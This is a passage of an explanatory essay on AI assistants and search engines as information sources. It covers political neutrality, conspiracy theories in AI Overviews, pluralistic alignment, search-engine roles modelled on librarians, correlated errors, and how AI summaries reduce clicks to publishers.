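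Direct requests for a political verdict seem rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations, but people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. More often they asked things like where a candidate stood on an issue. Those questions have factual answers, so a slant would be more likely to show in what Claude left out than in an open endorsement.

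The US government has its own requirements for the language models that federal agencies buy. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must put accuracy and scientific inquiry first and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

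Companies can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and test results. This demand is modest and sensible because it lets outsiders look for a slant. The principles require accuracy on facts and neutrality on ideology, but they don't settle which questions belong in which category. The order's opponents would call its only example of ideology a matter of fairness. And since a federal health agency now disputes the consensus on vaccines and autism, a company selling to the government can't assume that its customer will agree with researchers about what is fact.

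### Conspiracy theories in AI Overviews

To study how Google sorts questions in practice, Kasianenko and colleagues spent a week in January 2026 collecting the first page of results for searches about two conspiracy theories. The first is that aircraft trails are "chemtrails", part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The second is that "15-minute cities", a planning idea for putting shops and services near people's homes, are a plot by a global elite to monitor and control residents. Some searches used neutral wording, and others used words a believer might choose, such as "15 minute city segregation".

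Most AI Overviews for the believers' searches rejected the conspiracy theory, but often just called it misinformation without explaining why it was wrong. The summaries rarely mentioned the chemtrails theory, but 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The ordinary results for believers' searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories, but readers can see that those claims come from a video or a post. A summary presents the same claim as if it came from Google, next to the planners' account.

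The 12.5% depends on how the researchers sorted claims. Their example is a summary that compares 15-minute cities with "smart cities", which use sensors and networks to manage services. According to the summary, critics focus on control, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Surveillance by smart cities is a real subject of debate, unlike the plot. The summary confused the two, and a reader could easily take it as support for the theory, but another researcher might have counted it differently.

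Researchers criticised Google over chemtrails in 2015, and the company demoted the offending results. The 15-minute cities theory is newer. Google therefore seems to handle false claims better once people have complained about them, which does little to help with new ones. A Google spokesperson said that the summaries, like traditional search, aim to match web content "to the words in your query". This is a reasonable way to find pages but a poor way to decide what is true, because people who believe a false theory will search with the same words that its supporters use on their pages.

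### Who sets the range?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) proposes that an assistant respond to a disputed question by setting out all the reasonable answers in one reply. It calls this "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Asked about school uniforms, the assistant would cover arguments about equality, cost, discipline and self-expression.

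The difficulty is the word "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, which is close to the expert test, or if large parts of the population would agree with it, which is the public test. The vaccine claim counts as reasonable only if 13% of Americans is a large part of the population.

Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues developed a way to measure this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They had about 1,200 Americans rate how well answers from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. A view counted as covered if the people who held it felt represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean covering every view. This method lets the public decide which views an answer should include, which makes sense for a question about uniforms. On vaccines, however,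 an assistant could raise its score by making people who believe vaccines cause autism feel better represented.

The person asking could set the range of answers instead. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, describe several roles a search engine could play. A "Customer Servant" returns whatever matches the query as typed, much as Google's spokesperson described. A "Librarian" tries to work out what the person actually wants, asks clarifying questions and offers a range of options. The Librarian also learns people's tastes, and might recommend more books on faked moon landings to someone who has borrowed a few. That suits a reader who enjoys the genre, but it would narrow the range for someone trying to find out whether the landings happened.

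In practice, AI companies decide which views count as reasonable. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants to avoid "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it would be doing if its models obeyed or refused instructions according to its own view of what is good for society. OpenAI has also promised never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. But deciding that slavery is outside the range of reasonable views and euthanasia is inside it is also a moral judgment, though an easy one. And a promise about deliberate slant doesn't cover a view that a model omits because it was rare in the training text.

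No single party seems fit to set the range of views for every question. Researchers in a field are best placed to judge the factual parts, provided they also report how good the evidence is. They have no special authority on values, so a survey of what people think is a better guide to which views to include there. For the few hundred topics people argue about most, a company could draw on both and publish which claims its assistant treats as settled, on what evidence, and which views it includes on the rest. Critics could then dispute the entry for 15-minute cities directly instead of inferring it from a week of search results.

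## Whether lessons from the library desk hold for a machine

The Librarian is only one of four roles that Coghlan and colleagues describe for a search engine. They adapted the approach from medical ethics, where Emanuel and Emanuel had compared doctors who give patients the facts and let them choose with doctors who steer them towards a treatment. Here is roughly how each role would handle one of the paper's examples, a search for "COVID-19 vaccination alters DNA in humans":

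| Role | What the search engine would return |
|---|---|
| Customer Servant | Pages that match those words |
| Librarian | Pages the person probably wants, judged partly from past searches |
| Journalist | Some of those pages, but with accurate ones moved higher |
| Teacher | Accurate pages and explanations of the myth, with false pages hidden or far down |

### For and against the Librarian

Coghlan and colleagues prefer the Librarian to the Customer Servant in many circumstances, because people often don't know which words to use. Someone who wants the nearest open vaccination clinic might type "closest vaccine centre" or "open covid clinic", and a search engine that only matched words could return very different pages for each.

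One objection to the Librarian is that it may guess wrong, and another is that it will help people find falsehoods if they want them. The second problem is worse in an epidemic because a misinformed person can infect others, and this is the paper's main argument for the Journalist. Coghlan and colleagues think the Teacher goes too far, since most people searching during the pandemic weren't trying to become experts on viruses. They don't choose an overall winner.

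Both objections apply less to real librarians. The paper's Librarian relies heavily on clues such as location, past searches and other users' clicks, whereas a reference librarian can ask the reader directly. The Librarian is also "value neutral", a simplification acknowledged in the paper. Real librarians decide what to stock and help readers check whether sources are reliable, so they already do part of the Journalist's job.

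Coghlan and colleagues expect language models to push search towards the Teacher. A model that writes one answer must leave out most of the available information, and its developers train it to refuse some requests. But librarians who gave maximum service also left information out. The chemists in Rothstein's example read a report instead of the literature, though they presumably knew who wrote the report and could ask to see its sources.

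### Faster answers and longer memories

The Ontario librarians took nearly 14 minutes per question, while an assistant can reply in seconds. If it guesses wrong, the person can ask again. The parent who gets an answer about adults can type "I meant a child" and get a better one. A wrong guess therefore wastes less time than it would at a desk, which weakens the case for asking first.

This works only if the person notices the problem. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using both chat and web search, one participant asked the chatbot for studies that supported its answer. Another accepted a reply because it "actually sounds logical".

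An assistant may also know things that a librarian would have to ask about. If the parent discussed the boy's bedtime with it last week, it doesn't need to ask his age. Information Matters' *Right Answers to Wrong Questions* (2025) describes how workers at information desks catch mistaken requests. They look for anything that doesn't fit where the person is or what the person is working on, then help correct the request. An assistant with a record of earlier conversations could do some of this.

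But an assistant can draw the wrong conclusion from the record. The same parent might be asking about melatonin for their own jet lag on a trip to Tokyo. A quick check such as "Is this for your son?" would still be worthwhile and would take less effort than a full interview.

The assistant can also combine a study, a guideline and the boy's age into an answer that no single source contains. Librarians could do this in a written report, but rarely had time to do it for the public. Nobody has reviewed the combination, however, so the answer may be wrong for the boy even if each source is right about its own patients.

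### One error, many readers

Suppose 1,000 people each ask the same 100 questions, and 91% of the replies are right. If different librarians answer and make separate mistakes, about 90 people get a wrong answer to each question. If one assistant gives everyone the same replies, all 1,000 people get wrong answers to the same nine questions.

Both cases produce 9,000 wrong answers. But someone misled by a librarian probably has a friend who asked the same question and got the right answer, whereas someone misled by the assistant has friends who were misled in the same way. The contrast is less sharp in practice because real assistants vary their replies. A developer who learns of an error can also correct it for everyone.

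Asking a different system may not help much either. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) tested nine systems, including search engines, language models and AI summaries. All three kinds did better when the correct answer was yes than when it was no. The researchers suggest that web pages more often support a claim directly than contradict it. The same imbalance appeared among the search results in Bink's 2026 experiment.

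However, errors are becoming rarer. To find questions that chatbots get wrong, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) used a public collection in which people had compared two chatbots' answers and marked both as bad. Newer models answered most of those questions correctly. The questions that still caused trouble involved conflicting sources or easily missed details.

A library user can also look along the shelf and see what the librarian passed over, but someone reading an AI answer sees much less of what was available. Participants in *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) often looked beyond the top five results in ordinary search, but the AI answer engines drew mainly on the top two or three. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did. Someone who reads only the answer can't tell that local news is missing.

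### The dilemma of the direct answer

*The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), by Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein, links this loss to search engines' shift from listing sources to giving single answers. Users seem to prefer direct answers, but the paper argues that the drawbacks are greater than one might expect, for both users and developers.

Users face the trade-off described in Potthast's earlier talk, in which a direct answer is faster but can contain errors or overlook other possibilities. Developers can't easily avoid these drawbacks and keep the speed, because comparing sources takes the time that a direct answer is supposed to save.

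One reply is that many people lose nothing from getting a single answer. In *Beyond Accurate Answers*, Zhou and Liu (2023) discuss "good abandonment", in which someone leaves a results page without clicking because it already showed the answer they needed. A person who wants the boiling point of water doesn't need other possibilities. The dilemma is more serious for a parent deciding whether to continue nightly melatonin, who might never learn that stopping gradually or changing the bedtime routine was an option.

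### Searching in order to learn

Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, argue that finding a fact quickly is only one reason to search. People also search to explore and learn about unfamiliar subjects, and what they learn changes what they look for next. Someone who asks how tall Mount Fuji is needs a fact, but someone planning to climb it may not yet know what to ask.

In one of their examples, a tenant asks who can help them avoid eviction. Government offices, charities and predatory companies all have pages on the subject. A list of these pages lets the tenant see what kinds of help exist, while a written answer may blend several pages and link to only one or two.

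Shah and Bender's best example is someone in the United States looking for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse. The person may not know that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. A librarian might know this from earlier questions and ask about insurance. A results page would at least show the names of different insurers. Shah and Bender expected a chatbot to give a number without saying whose patients could call it. University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) reports that something similar happened to a friend of Bender's, who spent a long time on hold before reaching a nurse who couldn't help people on the friend's plan.

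Shah and Bender also worry that a direct answer seems final even when the question is bad. In 2021 Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. They think a search system should challenge such a question. A range of views wouldn't satisfy them either, unless readers could see how widely people hold each view and what kinds of sources support it.

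Part of their argument is out of date. They thought that language models were by design unsuited to arithmetic and reasoning, and that replacing a human specialist would take "science-fiction level advances". The abstract of a Google Research talk, *Generative Information Retrieval*, says that they had called such systems neither feasible nor desirable, and that search companies have since launched them. The launches show that such systems are feasible, but not that they are desirable. Current assistants could ask which insurer someone has, but GPT-5.4 rarely asked when the only thing missing from a question was its scope.

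Others think chat is particularly good for exploring. *Navigating Complex Search Tasks with AI Copilots* argues that AI can help most with complex search tasks. A working group at the 2019 seminar behind *Conversational Search* also thought conversation becomes more useful as tasks become more complex and exploratory, as when someone is learning about a recent diagnosis. The group saw less use for it when the need was simple or the situation highly ambiguous.

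Allu and Kagan's experiment seems to contradict this, because replacing a list of events with chat mainly hurt people who were exploring. But those people needed to see the options, whereas a patient with a new diagnosis may mostly need someone to explain it. Shah and Bender's argument is therefore strongest when someone is choosing among many options, as the tenant is. An assistant could address much of their concern by showing the list beside the answer.

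### Fewer clicks, but no better experience

Google already places AI summaries above its list of search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) studied how these summaries affect people's use of the list. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on desktop computers. Participants installed a browser extension and then searched as usual for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

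Google produced summaries for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times when they saw the summary and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. Agarwal and Sen's revised figures are a 39.8% drop in clicks on ordinary results and a 34.5% rise in searches without such a click. The 38% and 33% cited by Xu and colleagues come from an earlier draft. The two groups behaved much the same on searches that didn't trigger a summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference.

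The 39.8% applies only to searches with a summary. Across all searches, the draft's figures imply a drop of about 19%, from 0.64 clicks to 0.52.

People with and without summaries gave nearly identical ratings, about 4 out of 5, for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. More than 95% of each group either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure. Summaries could still be useful, because one survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search, and the experiment didn't test whether people ended up with correct answers.

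Google has said the remaining clicks are higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this in how long people stayed on the websites or how often they left immediately.

People sent to AI Mode gave ratings of about 3, and many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around it. Those who stayed were probably the most tolerant, so the true ratings may be lower. But the extension sent people to AI Mode even when they only wanted to reach a particular website, so these ratings are weak evidence about people who choose to use it.

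### Who pays for the sources

A library usually buys its books, so the publisher earns something even if readers never visit its website. Search engines have mostly sent websites visitors instead of payment, and those visitors bring advertising income and sometimes subscribe. An AI summary uses the websites' work but sends them fewer people. Links inside the summaries produced only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data.

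The experiment found no measurable change in clicks on advertisements in the search results, though it could have missed a small effect. This suggests that the loss falls on the websites and doesn't reduce Google's advertising income, so Google has little immediate financial reason to send more people to its sources.

Coghlan and colleagues leave profit out of their four roles, though in a footnote they suggest "Corporate Lackey" as a name for a fifth. They warn that a company with so much influence over what people read may not use it in the public's interest. Bender (2024), in *Information Access as a Public Good*, wants more support for libraries for this reason, and writes that "Democracy means shared governance, not just broad access." Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge that public ownership is also risky, because a government could use a search engine to influence voters.

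Agarwal and Sen discuss several remedies. Britain's competition regulator has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI summaries, but a publisher that opts out still loses visitors if a summary made from other sites appears above its link. Payment for each citation would give publishers some money but no regular readers. Licensing could replace some lost advertising income, though large publishers would probably negotiate better terms than small ones. More prominent links would address the loss of visitors directly, if people clicked on them.

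If good publishers withdraw their work or can't afford to continue, the summaries will get worse too. An independent health website that depends on advertising would probably lose more than a pediatricians' association, which doesn't need advertising to publish its advice on melatonin, or a supplement shop, which earns its money from sales. Yet the independent website may be the one that compares the other two. A two-week experiment can't show whether such websites are closing.
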